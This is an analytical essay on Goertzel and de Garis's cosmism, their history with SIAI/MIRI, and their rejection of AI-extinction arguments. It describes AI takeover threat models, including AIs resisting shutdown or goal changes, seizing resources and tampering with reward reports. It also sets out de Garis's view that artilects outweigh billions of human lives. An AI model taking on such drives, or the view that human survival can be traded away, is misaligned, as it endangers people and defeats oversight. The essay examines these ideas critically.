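# Cosmist AGI developers as opponents of AI existential-risk concern

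## The terms and the people up to 2010

Modern cosmism is the view that humans should merge with technology, create new kinds of minds and spread through the universe. Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, is its best-known living advocate. He has spent most of his career trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think and learn across domains at least as well as a human. He also did much to make that phrase the name of a research field. Since 2017 he has led SingularityNET, a project to build AGI on open networks that no single company owns.

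Goertzel is also among the earliest and most persistent critics of the argument that AGI will probably kill everyone. The best-known defender of that argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The two men disagree about whether people should be building AGI now, the question each cares about most. Since 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have treated cosmism and worry about AI extinction as parts of a single ideology, which they call TESCREAL after the initials of seven movements. But Goertzel, the most explicit cosmist in AI, has long argued against that worry, which is odd if the two outlooks belong together.

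The early history explains some of the confusion. For about ten years, the future opponents belonged to one small circle, read the same mailing lists, and shared a book and later a research budget.

### Cosmism, AGI and existential risk

Goertzel's own definition of cosmism is broader than the one above. *What Is Cosmism?*, a page of the *Cosmist Manifesto* that he was publishing online by 2010, describes a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Its followers pursue joy, growth and freedom for all beings, and they hold every belief open to revision. The definition does not mention machines. *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism* (Prisco, 2015) quotes with approval a later summary by Goertzel, R.U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, which also does not require cosmists to commit to AGI or mind uploading (copying a mind into a computer) as the best way forward. Read literally,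 then, cosmism is compatible with never building AGI. In practice, the leading modern cosmists want it built. They are Goertzel, his friend and fellow AI researcher Hugo de Garis, and the Italian futurist writer Giulio Prisco. They differ over what becomes of ordinary humans afterwards, a question that de Garis, unlike Goertzel, expected to cause a world war.

The name is older than any of these people. Russian cosmism, a current of thought from the late nineteenth century, called for conquering death and settling space. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, taught that humanity's common task was to bring every dead ancestor back to life by scientific means. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, worked out how much speed a rocket gains by burning a given share of its mass. He wanted rockets because he thought humanity could mature only by leaving the Earth. Prisco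 calls the Russian version an explicitly religious outlook and links it to the modern one through the idea of technological resurrection. Goertzel connects the two more loosely. In a comment under his definition of cosmism, he professed "great spiritual and conceptual sympathy" with the Russians, but the definition largely ignored the particulars of earlier uses of the word. Neither Fedorov nor Tsiolkovsky had a view about AGI, and the later dispute doesn't depend on their ideas.

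The term AGI distinguishes a broadly capable machine from narrow systems such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do nothing else. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who thought their field had become too narrow and wanted to return to its original, broader aim. AGI in this sense requires less than superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. As IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses the term, a system as capable as an ordinary person would be AGI but not superintelligent. The extinction argument is about superintelligence, so it needs a further step from AGI to superintelligence.

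An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in 2002. The second part of the definition covers outcomes in which people survive but can never recover, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Cosmists disagree with nearly everybody else about whether it also covers a future full of minds that are no longer human, or whether such a future would fulfill humanity's potential.

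### The argument that AGI will probably kill everyone

The shortest sound version of the argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. On this view, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee kindness, because a machine might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still not have the goal of acting on it.

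Many different goals also call for the same means. A machine whose only goal is to prove theorems will prove more of them if nobody switches it off or rewrites its goal, and if it controls more computers and electricity. It could harm people without hating them, because they are in its way or are using resources that it could put to other purposes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in 2008 at the first AGI conference. Goertzel chaired the conference's programme committee, according to UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*.

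A machine that can do AI research can work on its own design, the improved machine can do the same work better, and so on. If each round is quick, the result is a hard takeoff, a very fast rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Nobody knows how likely a hard takeoff is, but if one happened, engineers couldn't make AI safe the way they normally make things safe, by building one, watching it fail and fixing it.

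The remaining difficulty is saying what humans want. Human values are numerous, they conflict, and people apply them with much unspoken judgement. A machine told to maximise reported happiness may take control of the reports instead of making people happier. Yudkowsky uses the term "Friendly AI" for an AGI designed so that its goals reliably stay good for humans. *Artificial general intelligence*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum he started, sorts AGIs into Friendly and Unfriendly by comparing their preferences with those of humans. According to the entry, an Unfriendly AGI would pose a large existential risk.

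In the full argument, somebody builds an AGI before anybody has solved the problem of specifying values, its goals differ from human goals, it becomes superintelligent before anyone can correct it, and it takes what humans need to live. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) conceded that a similar line of reasoning makes sense for anyone who accepts the premises, and he has never claimed that the argument is a fallacy.

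Orthogonality, though, is only a claim about which minds can exist. It doesn't tell us which goals the people who build AGI are likely to produce, so one could accept it and still expect the first AGIs to be decent. The "probably" in the conclusion depends mainly on the claim that builders will make mistakes when they try to specify human values, and that even a small mistake is fatal. A hard takeoff makes the danger worse by removing second chances, but the argument could survive without it if people failed to notice a slow loss of control or could not agree on how to respond. Goertzel disputes the step from possible to probable. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he grants that one could in theory pair an arbitrarily intelligent mind with an arbitrarily stupid value system, but denies that minds tend to turn out this way.

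### Possible, probable, and a reason to stop

Much of the dispute is hard to follow because people on every side treat three claims as one: that AGI could cause human extinction, that it probably will, and that developers should therefore stop or slow down.

Goertzel accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, but denies that this is likely or that developers should hold back. In 2010 he agreed with Bostrom that in the worst case AGI could wipe out humanity, and added that nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could do so too. Fifteen years later he told Yudkowsky that nobody can be certain AGI will not lead to extinction.

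Goertzel's doubts about the odds of extinction from AGI do not by themselves justify his opposition to a halt. Someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred thinks extinction very unlikely, yet one per cent of eight billion people is eighty million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born, and plenty of people would call that reason enough to wait. Conversely, someone might think extinction likely and still build AGI, on the grounds that rivals will not stop and a careful builder had better get there first. Goertzel therefore also needs premises about what AGI is good for and whether a halt could happen at all. He supplied both in 2010, writing that advanced AGI might be humanity's best hope of surviving its other inventions, and that the human race was not going to stop technological progress voluntarily.

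### Mailing lists and a company called Webmind

In the 1990s, serious discussion of superintelligence took place by email. The Extropians list was for followers of extropianism, an optimistic and mostly libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Yudkowsky was active there as a young man and was not a pessimist at the time. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he published the first version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in 1998, at about nineteen, and sent "The Plan to Singularity" to the Extropians and two other lists on 1 January 2000. SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), a list about transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risks, received its first message a month later.

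Goertzel was also on SL4. In the summer of 2001 he circulated *Cognitive Bioscience* (Goertzel 2001) there, which contained a business plan for a company that would analyse gene and protein data. It also included an appeal for donations to what he called the Real AI Institute, so that work towards "real AI" could carry on alongside the company. He could ask this list to fund an attempt to build a thinking machine, which shows how far the community then was from regarding such attempts as a threat to be stopped.

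Goertzel needed the money because his first company, Webmind, had just failed. A week after it closed, he told its story in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001). In late 1996 he was a research fellow in Perth, Australia, and had posted an article online about the "global brain", a transhuman intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. Lisa Pazer, who had recently quit her job as a Wall Street analyst, came across it. Goertzel moved back to the United States in early 1997, and about a year later Pazer's family put up enough money to keep a company of six founders going for a few months. Its goal was to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. Goertzel thought that no one person could build a global brain, but that a program that read the Internet, understood much of it and wrote new material back might jolt the network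 into becoming a new form of life. His ambition was recognisably the same in 2010, when readers argued with him about his cosmist manifesto.

The design followed what he called the psynet model, which he had worked out in four academic books. It describes a mind as a self-organizing system of many small agents. The agents act somewhat independently, recognize patterns in one another, create new agents, and together form larger patterns of organization. Goertzel tried for years to turn this into a rigorous mathematical theory and admits that he failed. The extinction argument usually assumes a single fixed goal that the whole machine serves, and the psynet model has no obvious place for one. When Goertzel complained in 2025 that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure mathematical optimization, he was defending a view of minds that he had held since before they met.

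Webmind repeatedly needed new money to survive. To bring in revenue, its engineers built a program that predicted financial markets by combining standard numerical analysis with analysis of the news. A column in the Wall Street Journal attracted wealthy readers who were willing to invest. A partner in the firm's first venture-capital backer told investors it was the best cocktail-party investment they would ever see, because they would be rich if it worked and, if it failed, could say they had been in on a really interesting swindle. The staff grew to more than 120, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. In the spring of 2001, when Webmind announced that bankruptcy was extremely likely, its managers still described an AI engine with "true human-level intelligence" that they had scheduled for completion in mid-2002. The company closed on 2 April.

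That schedule was far too short, and Goertzel conceded at the time that real machine intelligence was taking longer than he had projected. But anyone who feared AGI and believed him would have seen Webmind in 2000 as a well-staffed firm about two years from building the most dangerous invention in history.

### Yudkowsky's visit

Yudkowsky seems to have taken him at his word. Goertzel recalls that in 2000 Yudkowsky came to Webmind's office in New York to persuade the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety and making AGI good for everyone. On the same visit he showed Goertzel Flare, a new programming language he was developing specifically to create AGI. Goertzel finds this contradictory, and in his opinion Yudkowsky has swung for decades between saying that only he can build safe AGI and saying that anyone who builds it will kill everyone.

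The only evidence for the details of the meeting is Goertzel's recollection, which he wrote down twenty-five years later in the middle of an argument. The surrounding dates fit it reasonably well. According to Timelines, SIAI formally launched the development of Flare in July 2001, under a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin, and cancelled it in 2003, so what Goertzel saw in 2000 was presumably an early design. SIAI was founded in July 2000, and its first tax filing gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so it began, at least on paper, as a competitor of Webmind.

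A person who believes that AGI will be deadly unless its designers first solve a hard problem can consistently ask other people to wait while he works on the problem himself. The position is a convenient one, and Goertzel, who had a payroll to meet, had reason to be irritated at hearing it from a visitor of about twenty. Yudkowsky was also changing his mind. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, a realization he later called his "naturalistic awakening". The visit falls at or near the start of that change. Someone who still hoped to build AGI but had begun to see why it might go wrong might well arrive with both a programming language and a warning. What Goertzel describes as oscillation looks, over those few years, more like a gradual change of mind. His complaint has more force against the institute in later years, when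 it still hoped to design Friendly AI while its supporters told other builders to stop.

### The name of the field

Former Webmind staff also gave AGI its name. Goertzel recalled in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011) that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on approaches to powerful AI and needed a title. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too provocative. He disliked Ray Kurzweil's term "strong AI", partly because it implied that everybody else's systems were weak, and partly because the philosopher John Searle had already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He emailed his friends, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Legg later co-founded DeepMind and came to take the danger of extinction much more seriously than Goertzel did. Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives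 less, and it had the merit of recalling the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests.

Some years later, Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the term in a 1997 article. Gubrud was writing about the future of technology and its risks. His is the earliest use anyone has pointed out to Goertzel, but the term spread through its use by developers.

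Springer published the book, *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel gave the year as 2005, both in 2011 and in 2025, but bibliographies list it under 2007. In the book, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) said they were naming a previously unnamed body of work, which they distinguished from ordinary AI research by its explicit focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Both editors had a stake in that focus. Pennachin had been Webmind's head of research and development, and he and Goertzel were by then the chief architects of the Novamente AI Engine, a successor project that the book describes.

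Yudkowsky wrote one of the chapters, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a long account of how one might engineer a mind. He had announced a draft of it on SL4 in April 2002. Its inclusion is hard to explain if the two camps were separate from the beginning. The simplest explanation is that in 2002 Yudkowsky was still an AGI designer like the others. He differed from them in how much he thought could go wrong, but he was still trying to make much the same thing.

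### OpenCog and the title of Director of Research

By 2007 SIAI had adopted the new vocabulary. Its stated mission became to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and to foster a community of researchers working on it. Its executive director, Tyler Emerson, advertised research grants and fellowships as means of furthering "the nascent science of safe advanced AI" (Emerson 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*). Goertzel had a working AGI project, which an institute with that programme could reasonably want attached to it.

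The result was OpenCog, an open-source framework and one of the better-known attempts to build AGI. In 2008 SIAI gave the project a grant, and Goertzel's company Novamente contributed the software that its programmers had written between 2001 and 2007. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, supported eleven interns on the project that summer. Goertzel says the partnership was instrumental in launching OpenCog, though SIAI later became central to the case against building AGI.

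Goertzel received a title along with the money, and accounts differ on what it meant. In October 2010, when the events were still recent, he wrote that he had become Director of Research while SIAI was helping to fund OpenCog, and that OpenCog was the only research he ever directed there. Other people ran the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way led to no change. The institute lost interest in OpenCog after Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. After some delay, Goertzel gave up the title, which no longer described his work, but he stayed on as an adviser.

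In 2025 Goertzel gave a different account, saying he had "ended up as the Head of Research" at Yudkowsky's organisation for a time in the early 2000s. He said this gave them a chance to debate their differences at length and try, without much success, to reconcile them. He did not limit the job to OpenCog, and he dated it several years earlier. Torres has gone further, saying that the institute hired Goertzel to head it.

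The 2010 account is more credible, and there is little doubt about the date. Timelines dates the appointment to 2007 and the resignation to 2010. LessWrong's wiki entry *Ben Goertzel* lists him as holding the title in 2008, and a UMBC ebiquity page written before the 2009 AGI conference includes it among his current posts. OpenCog did not exist in the early 2000s. Goertzel was writing from memory in 2025 and appears to have misremembered the period. The error matters somewhat, because a reader who trusts it will think he directed research at the institute while Yudkowsky's fears were taking shape.

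Torres's version is wrong about the office. Goertzel did not run the institute, since Emerson was executive director from March 2004 until early 2009 and Vassar became president in February 2009. By his own account, Goertzel did not run its research either.

The scope of the job is the one point where a contemporary document speaks against the modest account. The undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation site makes the Director of Research responsible for overseeing the direction of the institute's whole research division. That may well be what the post was supposed to involve. But biographies of this kind describe duties as the title implies them, and Goertzel in 2010 was giving a smaller account of himself than the title allowed, which people seldom do without reason. Timelines, relying on the institute's own published history, likewise limits his work there to OpenCog and related projects.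 (For his departure it relies on Goertzel's post, so on that point it is no independent check.)

Goertzel was therefore an outside researcher whose project the institute partly funded. He had a grand title, but his responsibilities were limited to that project. The role was enough to put him on friendly terms with the people he was about to contradict. In October 2010 he was still advising SIAI, and Vassar sat on the board of Humanity+, the transhumanist association that Goertzel chaired.

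## What de Garis's and Goertzel's cosmism says about human extinction, 2004–2010

In 2010, Goertzel publicly rejected SIAI's main argument and published a book about cosmism. The two may be connected, since someone who wants new kinds of minds to fill the universe may not be much troubled by the prospect that they will replace us. Hugo de Garis, who was calling the builders of superintelligent machines "Cosmists" more than ten years earlier, was horrified by that prospect but wanted the machines anyway. Goertzel's position is milder and harder to determine.

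### De Garis and the artilect war

De Garis was one of the builders. Born in Sydney in 1947, he studied mathematics and physics, took up AI at forty, and spent most of the 1990s in Japan developing hardware for artificial brains. He had written about the moral problem before he went there, in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990). His names for the two sides were in circulation by August 1997, when Hal Finney summarised a magazine interview with him in a mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997). De Garis made the case at length in a manuscript of *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), published the book in 2005, and condensed the argument in a 2008 conference paper of the same title.

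An artilect (short for "artificial intellect") is a machine of godlike intelligence. De Garis bases "godlike" on an estimate of processing speed. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at most about 10 bits per second, so the whole brain processes at most about 10¹⁶ bits per second. He expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020. A handheld object contains roughly 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, or 10²⁴ times as many as a brain, and an asteroid-sized artilect would be another 10¹² times faster. In 2020, commercial memory was still far from one bit per atom. De Garis also grants that raw speed is not intelligence, and he relied on neuroscience to supply the rest. But his moral argument doesn't depend on these numbers,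 because it requires only machines so far above us that our wishes don't matter to them.

The Cosmists want to build artilects and the Terrans want to stop them. In 2008 de Garis added a possible third camp, the Cyborgs, who hope to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. He had earlier called it naive to think this would avoid the conflict. He argued that a speck of the added material would out-compute the brain it sat in, and that a Terran would see the result as an artilect in human disguise.

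De Garis gives the Cosmists six arguments. Only the first three are reasons to want artilects: human concerns are tiny beside the cosmos, which artilects could explore and understand; building them would satisfy the religious impulse without superstition; and it would amount to making gods. The other three are that it is human nature to strive, that the artificial-brain industry will become the world's largest, and that neither the American nor the Chinese military will let the other get ahead in robot soldiers. These are mostly reasons to expect that somebody will build artilects, and a Terran could accept all three and be more frightened as a result.

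The Terrans' main argument is that artilects might come to regard humans as pests. De Garis compares our position with that of a mosquito, which people swat even though it is more intricate than anything twentieth-century engineers could make. He also thinks that artilects will be too complicated to design, so engineers will have to evolve them by trial and selection, and nobody will be able to predict what they do. The only way to eliminate the risk is never to build them.

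In de Garis's scenario, this leads to war in steps. Household robots get smarter every year, and their owners begin to ask where it will end. Political parties form around the question. Then people start to assassinate the heads of robot companies and burn down their factories. The Terrans believe it will be too late to fight artilects once they exist, so they seize the world government and begin killing Cosmists. But the Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and have armed themselves. To estimate the number of dead, de Garis extends a curve from the Napoleonic wars (1 million) through the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million) to the late twenty-first century, where it reaches the billions, which he calls "gigadeath".

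Three points on a graph are poor grounds for such a forecast, and no war since 1945 has come close to the third. But the logic of the first strike depends on whether enough people will believe that their species is about to lose control for good, not on the graph. In this scenario, humans kill other humans to prevent something worse. De Garis sometimes also uses "gigadeath" for a massacre by artilects, but he treats the two dangers differently. In the manuscript he calls the war almost certain, whereas he considers the extermination of humanity by artilects a risk that nobody can rule out and gives no probability for it.

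### How de Garis weighs the two

De Garis writes, "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist," and says that never building artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy". In the Vice interview *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, he similarly called it tragic for human development to stop at today's "puny" level.

De Garis explains the judgement with a story. A visitor with godlike powers comes to Earth three billion years ago, when all life is bacterial, and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that none can give rise to many-celled creatures. There will be no plants or animals, no Einstein and no Beethoven's Ninth. Most of us would call that a tragedy, although the rise of larger creatures was bad for the countless bacteria they ate. If artilects wipe out billions of humans, de Garis says, we should ask what they will create that is to them what the Ninth is to us, and admit that we are too stupid to know.

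De Garis does care about the people who would die. The Nazis murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He describes a recurring nightmare in which artilects kill his descendants, and he explicitly asks whether he is a monster. For about ten years he presented both sides in his lectures without choosing, until friends accused him of hypocrisy. Even after choosing, he called himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, and he said he was writing so that humanity could stop people like him if it wished. He saw no need to stop yet, because he thought machines would be useful and not very dangerous for another thirty or forty years, and he thought the world should use that time to decide. When he asked his audiences to vote, he expected nine in ten to be Terrans. They usually divided about evenly, even after he made the lecture more frightening.

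De Garis's bacteria analogy supports less than he wants it to. Larger organisms killed a great many bacteria, but bacteria still exist in enormous numbers, so the analogy fits a future in which humans survive as a minor species. Preventing new life from arising also differs from killing people who are already alive and have plans, and one can regret the loss of new life without accepting that people should be killed to create it. The argument from cosmic scale has a similar weakness, because if the size of the universe makes human deaths trivial, it also makes an asteroid-sized mind among a trillion trillion stars trivial.

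De Garis's conclusion rests mainly on a judgement of worth. He says that for Cosmists one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings. On that valuation, almost any risk to humanity is acceptable, whether the chance of extinction is one in a thousand or nine in ten. A cosmist of his kind can therefore fully accept the pessimists' forecast and still recommend building artilects.

### Goertzel's principle of voluntary joyous growth

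In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) asked what would make the outcome of a "transcension" good. He took the word from a novel by Damien Broderick and used it for a fundamental, technology-driven change in the nature of life and mind. The change could be sudden, as in a hard takeoff, or take centuries. Goertzel wanted to find values that would hold for minds of any kind and still give humans some protection.

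Goertzel first considers simply maximising happiness. The best universe might then be a single endless wave of pleasure, with no life or thought that we would recognise. He adds growth to exclude this, defining it as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But a superintelligence that pursued only happiness and growth would have a motive to replace humans, who are far from maximally happy and whose matter it could put to better use. Goertzel acknowledges that a universe run on "joyous growth" would probably not include the human race, and that the principle would permit someone to kill unhappy or unproductive minds painlessly and put better ones in their place. He therefore adds choice, and calls the result "voluntary joyous growth".

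Choice is the only one of the three that protects people who want to stay as they are, and he does not make it absolute. He says that one has to weigh the aims against each other. He gives no formula, but the simplest version would be

V = a × happiness + b × growth + c × choice,

where a, b and c say how much each counts. Whatever fixed value c has, a large enough gain in the other two terms will outweigh the harm of overriding what humans choose. He also says what to do when two beings want incompatible things, which is to side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth in the universe as a whole. If a superintelligence wanted the matter that makes up the Earth, it would win under this rule nearly every time, since it could presumably do more with it. Elsewhere in the essay he says that AIs would still respect the choices of individual humans, and also that those choices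 would enter into the calculation. Those are two promises, and the second is much weaker than the first.

Goertzel considered giving choice priority, so that happiness and growth would matter only when wills conflict. He liked this version less because it would let minds retreat forever into private video games. It would not have helped much in a dispute over the Earth, since that is a conflict of wills. He also described a principle of preserving humanity even against the wishes of humans, but knew of no serious transhumanist who held it. In the end he voted for voluntary joyous growth, while admitting to "strong inclinations" towards the variants on either side of it, including plain joyous growth, which does not protect choice.

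Nietzsche admired people who know when to die and do it well. In what he calls the "Tao of Speciecide", Goertzel imagines a whole species recognizing that its time has come and choosing to end itself gracefully. He immediately says that he is being outrageous on purpose. He has a strong personal bias in favour of humanity and would never act against it, but he does not know whether its survival is best "in a general sense". He thinks a legacy of voluntary joyous growth is much more important than whether the human race as such lasts for millions of years.

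### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

The practical half of the essay is more cautious than its philosophy. Goertzel thought that nanotechnology and genetic engineering might eventually make it easy for a moderately intelligent person to destroy all life, and that people would not give them up. He saw two serious responses. The first, "AI Buddha", was to build an AGI on the principle of voluntary joyous growth and let it improve itself without limit. The second, "AI Big Brother", was to build an AGI somewhat smarter than humans whose main goal is stability. It would watch everyone, prevent anybody from developing dangerous technology, and leave its own design unchanged. He found this unappealing but conceded that it might be the best option if nobody could work out in time what happens to an AGI that keeps rewriting itself.

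In 2004 Goertzel planned to study the danger before deciding how fast to build AGI. Researchers would first build AI below the human level, study how its goals changed as it modified itself, and explain the results to the public. If self-modifying AGI looked too dangerous, they would build the stable guardian and proceed very slowly. If the danger looked acceptable compared with the alternatives, they would build AGI as fast as possible and teach it good values. In either case the last step was to "hope for the best". Goertzel was a committed cosmist, but his plan set out conditions under which he would accept a slowdown.

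Goertzel doubted that anyone could promise people that they could go on living ordinary human lives after a transcension. Without that promise, builders would have to lie, persuade people that the risk was worth taking, or go ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion because it respected choice. He also expected specific rules such as "Don't kill humans" to disappear as an AGI rewrote itself, and thought that abstract principles like voluntary joyous growth had a better chance of lasting. If he was right, builders could not protect humanity with a direct command and would have to trust that minds devoted to joy, growth and choice would still see a reason to leave humans alone.

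### The convictions and principles of the manifesto

Six years later, *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel 2010) made joy, growth and choice part of a general philosophy of life. Goertzel wrote the first draft as blog posts, in a few eighteen-hour days in 2009. The book opens with ten convictions that Giulio Prisco wrote for the mailing list of the Order of Cosmic Engineers and that Goertzel edited and extended.

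According to these convictions, humans will merge with technology, and while some will remain human, others will grow into new forms of intelligence. They will develop sentient AI and mind uploading, so anyone who leaves biology behind can live indefinitely. They will spread to the stars, merge with other species there, and create virtual worlds where minds can live. They will learn to engineer spacetime and use such "future magic" to fulfill most of the promises of religion, including the resurrection of the dead, which was also an ambition of Russian cosmism. Intelligent life will come to steer the evolution of the cosmos. Material scarcity will largely end, and new ethical systems will emerge. These changes will deepen and improve experience for humans and for "our creations and successors".

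Prisco added a note explaining that "will" in the list expresses the intention of people who were confident that they could do these things and would try their hardest. Read as a forecast, the list would rule out human extinction, but confidence in what people can do implies little about the odds of an accident on the way. The only danger the list mentions is that minds might multiply until they exhaust the resources of the cosmos, and Prisco and Goertzel expect new systems of self-regulation to deal with it.

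Goertzel then gives twenty-seven principles of his own, warning that perhaps nobody else will accept all of them. The first is panpsychism, the view that everything has some form of awareness, or at least "proto-awareness". The second is that the universe as a whole quite likely has a mind too, which we can appreciate no better than a bacterium can appreciate ours. The third, patternism, matters most to his thinking about technology. He proposes to model the universe as a collection of patterns, and a mind as the set of patterns associated with an intelligent system. The self is one habitual pattern, and less real than it feels. On this view, a person can survive a change of physical material. If engineers copied Bob Jones's mind into a computer, the copy would be Bob Jones in the same sense that Bob Jones at 4:15 is the same mind as he was at 4:14.

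These ideas affect what a cosmist counts as extinction. If every human chose to upload, the biological species would end, but in Goertzel's view nobody would have died. The ideas offer no reassurance about a future in which AGI kills people, because the patterns that made up those people would be gone, even if their atoms and the universe kept some dim awareness.

The manifesto keeps the three values from 2004, which Goertzel now defines more fully. Growth is the creation of new patterns out of old ones, joy is the feeling of increasing unity, and choice is the capacity of individual minds to decide. Only choice requires individual minds, and he remarks that a cosmos without individuals could still contain joy and growth.

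### AI and risk in the manifesto

Goertzel thought in 2010 that superhuman AGI might arrive within a few decades, conceivably within one, and almost certainly during the 21st century. He did not present the book as a prediction of the Singularity, a period of technological change too fast for humans to follow, and said most of his points would hold if change came gradually. But he wrote that if a significant part of humanity passionately wanted a good Singularity within ten years, it would very probably happen. He thought that what people did in the coming decades might decide whether they had any descendants, and whether any of those were human.

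Goertzel writes that "We don't know and we can't know" what superhuman AGI will mean for humans. He expects humans to understand their artificial offspring quite well at first and to lose that ability as the machines improve themselves. He still wants to build them, because he sees intrinsic value in helping such minds come into existence, as there is in helping other people. He thinks most humans will eventually choose to become something similar, and that the rest should be free to refuse. In his view, cosmists should manage the risks intelligently and not avoid them out of fear. "Transhuman AGI? Bring it on!" he writes, adding that one should first design it with proper values.

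In a later, calmer chapter on building "gods", Goertzel says that nobody yet understands the balance of risk and benefit well, that it will take much more study to know whether building a god is the best course, and that cosmists should not rush into it. This is compatible with the earlier passage, since someone can be eager to do something and still want to study it first, but readers are more likely to remember the earlier passage.

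His argument for speed rests on the lack of coordination among developers, not on cosmism. He says that if a benevolent central committee controlled technology, it would almost surely make sense to develop powerful technologies very differently than we do now. But many groups are working without coordination, some with military aims. He therefore finds a strong though "not unassailable" case that well-meaning people should move fast, before others use the same technologies to dominate or destroy. Accepting this reasoning requires no interest in the cosmos, and a cosmist who believed that coordination was possible could reject it.

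### Whether the values make extinction acceptable

In the manifesto's chapter "Does Cosmism Advocate Human Extinction?", Goertzel answers no, because abolishing humans by force would be a serious violation of choice. He wants people to transform themselves into something more joyful, but he would not impose this on anyone who preferred to remain what he calls a "legacy human".

Several of Goertzel's principles weigh against an AGI destroying humanity, including compassion for other sentient beings and growth. His idea of growth requires continuity, so that old patterns develop into richer ones, and he says that selves without continuity vanish and give way to others. An AGI that killed humanity and used the material for something more complex would replace old patterns rather than develop them, which falls short of what Goertzel means by growth. In his twenty-seventh principle, he advises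 against battles with the "enemies" of cosmism and recommends looking for ways forward that benefit both sides. De Garis, by contrast, predicts a war, which Goertzel mentions in the book and hopes will never happen. An earlier version of the list, *Some Cosmist Principles* (Goertzel, 2010), published in January of that year, lacks the twenty-seventh principle.

Other parts of the doctrine, however, rank human survival below broader values. Goertzel values humans as sentient beings and complex patterns, but denies that they are uniquely important. He imagines a choice between a static, miserable, fascist world run by humans and a joyful, free and growing world without any, and says the cosmist answer is "obviously" the second. If the survival of humanity violently contradicted broader values, he says, "then the values would win." He adds that cosmists should not let legacy humans diminish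 the joy, growth and choice of others, and that continuity may be bad where it holds back the growth of minds.

Goertzel's example is loaded, because the human world in it is about as bad as he could make it. A harder comparison would be between a decent human world, with the usual pleasures and miseries, and a much better world that could exist only if humans disappeared. The second world would be better in terms of happiness and growth. Choice would be a reason to prefer the first if the humans object, but the new minds would make choices too, and there could be far more of them. The three values therefore don't guarantee that the human world is preferable. Goertzel plainly wants it to be, but a reader could adopt his principles, weigh them a little differently, and reach a view close to de Garis's.

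Goertzel's main reply is that nobody will have to choose. He advises cosmists to "obsolete the dilemma" by changing the technology or the point of view until the problem no longer arises, as birth control has largely done with abortion. Asked whether he would give up his work if he knew that AI would directly harm a massive number of people, he answered that this was probably a poor path to AGI and that there would be a better one. The advice may be good, but it can't settle whether a better path exists or whether people on the worse one have time to switch, which depends on engineering and politics.

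People who are free to refuse transcendence can also be exposed to a risk they would have refused, if someone builds an AGI with even a small chance of killing everyone. De Garis lists among the Terrans' complaints that the Cosmists gamble with other people's lives as well as their own. Goertzel had addressed this problem in 2004 by saying that builders should first persuade the majority. In the manifesto he writes that any guarantee of human well-being after a Singularity will be "bloody hard to come by", but he thinks one could come closer to guaranteeing a "controlled ascent" for humans who want to increase their powers gradually. He can therefore promise the most to people who have already agreed to leave the human condition. He respects the choice of those who refuse, but he can't assure them that a superintelligence will respect it too.

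### The odds of catastrophe

De Garis and Goertzel agree on most cosmist values. Both want godlike minds to exist, and neither thinks humans are uniquely important. They disagree about facts, such as whether frightened people will fight. De Garis expects a war that kills billions, while Goertzel merely can't rule one out. They also draw opposite conclusions from a shared premise, that humans will be feeble beside the new minds. De Garis concludes that artilects could exterminate us as easily as we swat a mosquito. Goertzel concludes that humans will be unable to disturb the joy and growth of the future universe, so the two need never conflict. Being harmless would remove self-defence as a motive for killing us. Artilects could still have other motives, such as wanting the matter and energy we use, and we would be too weak to resist.

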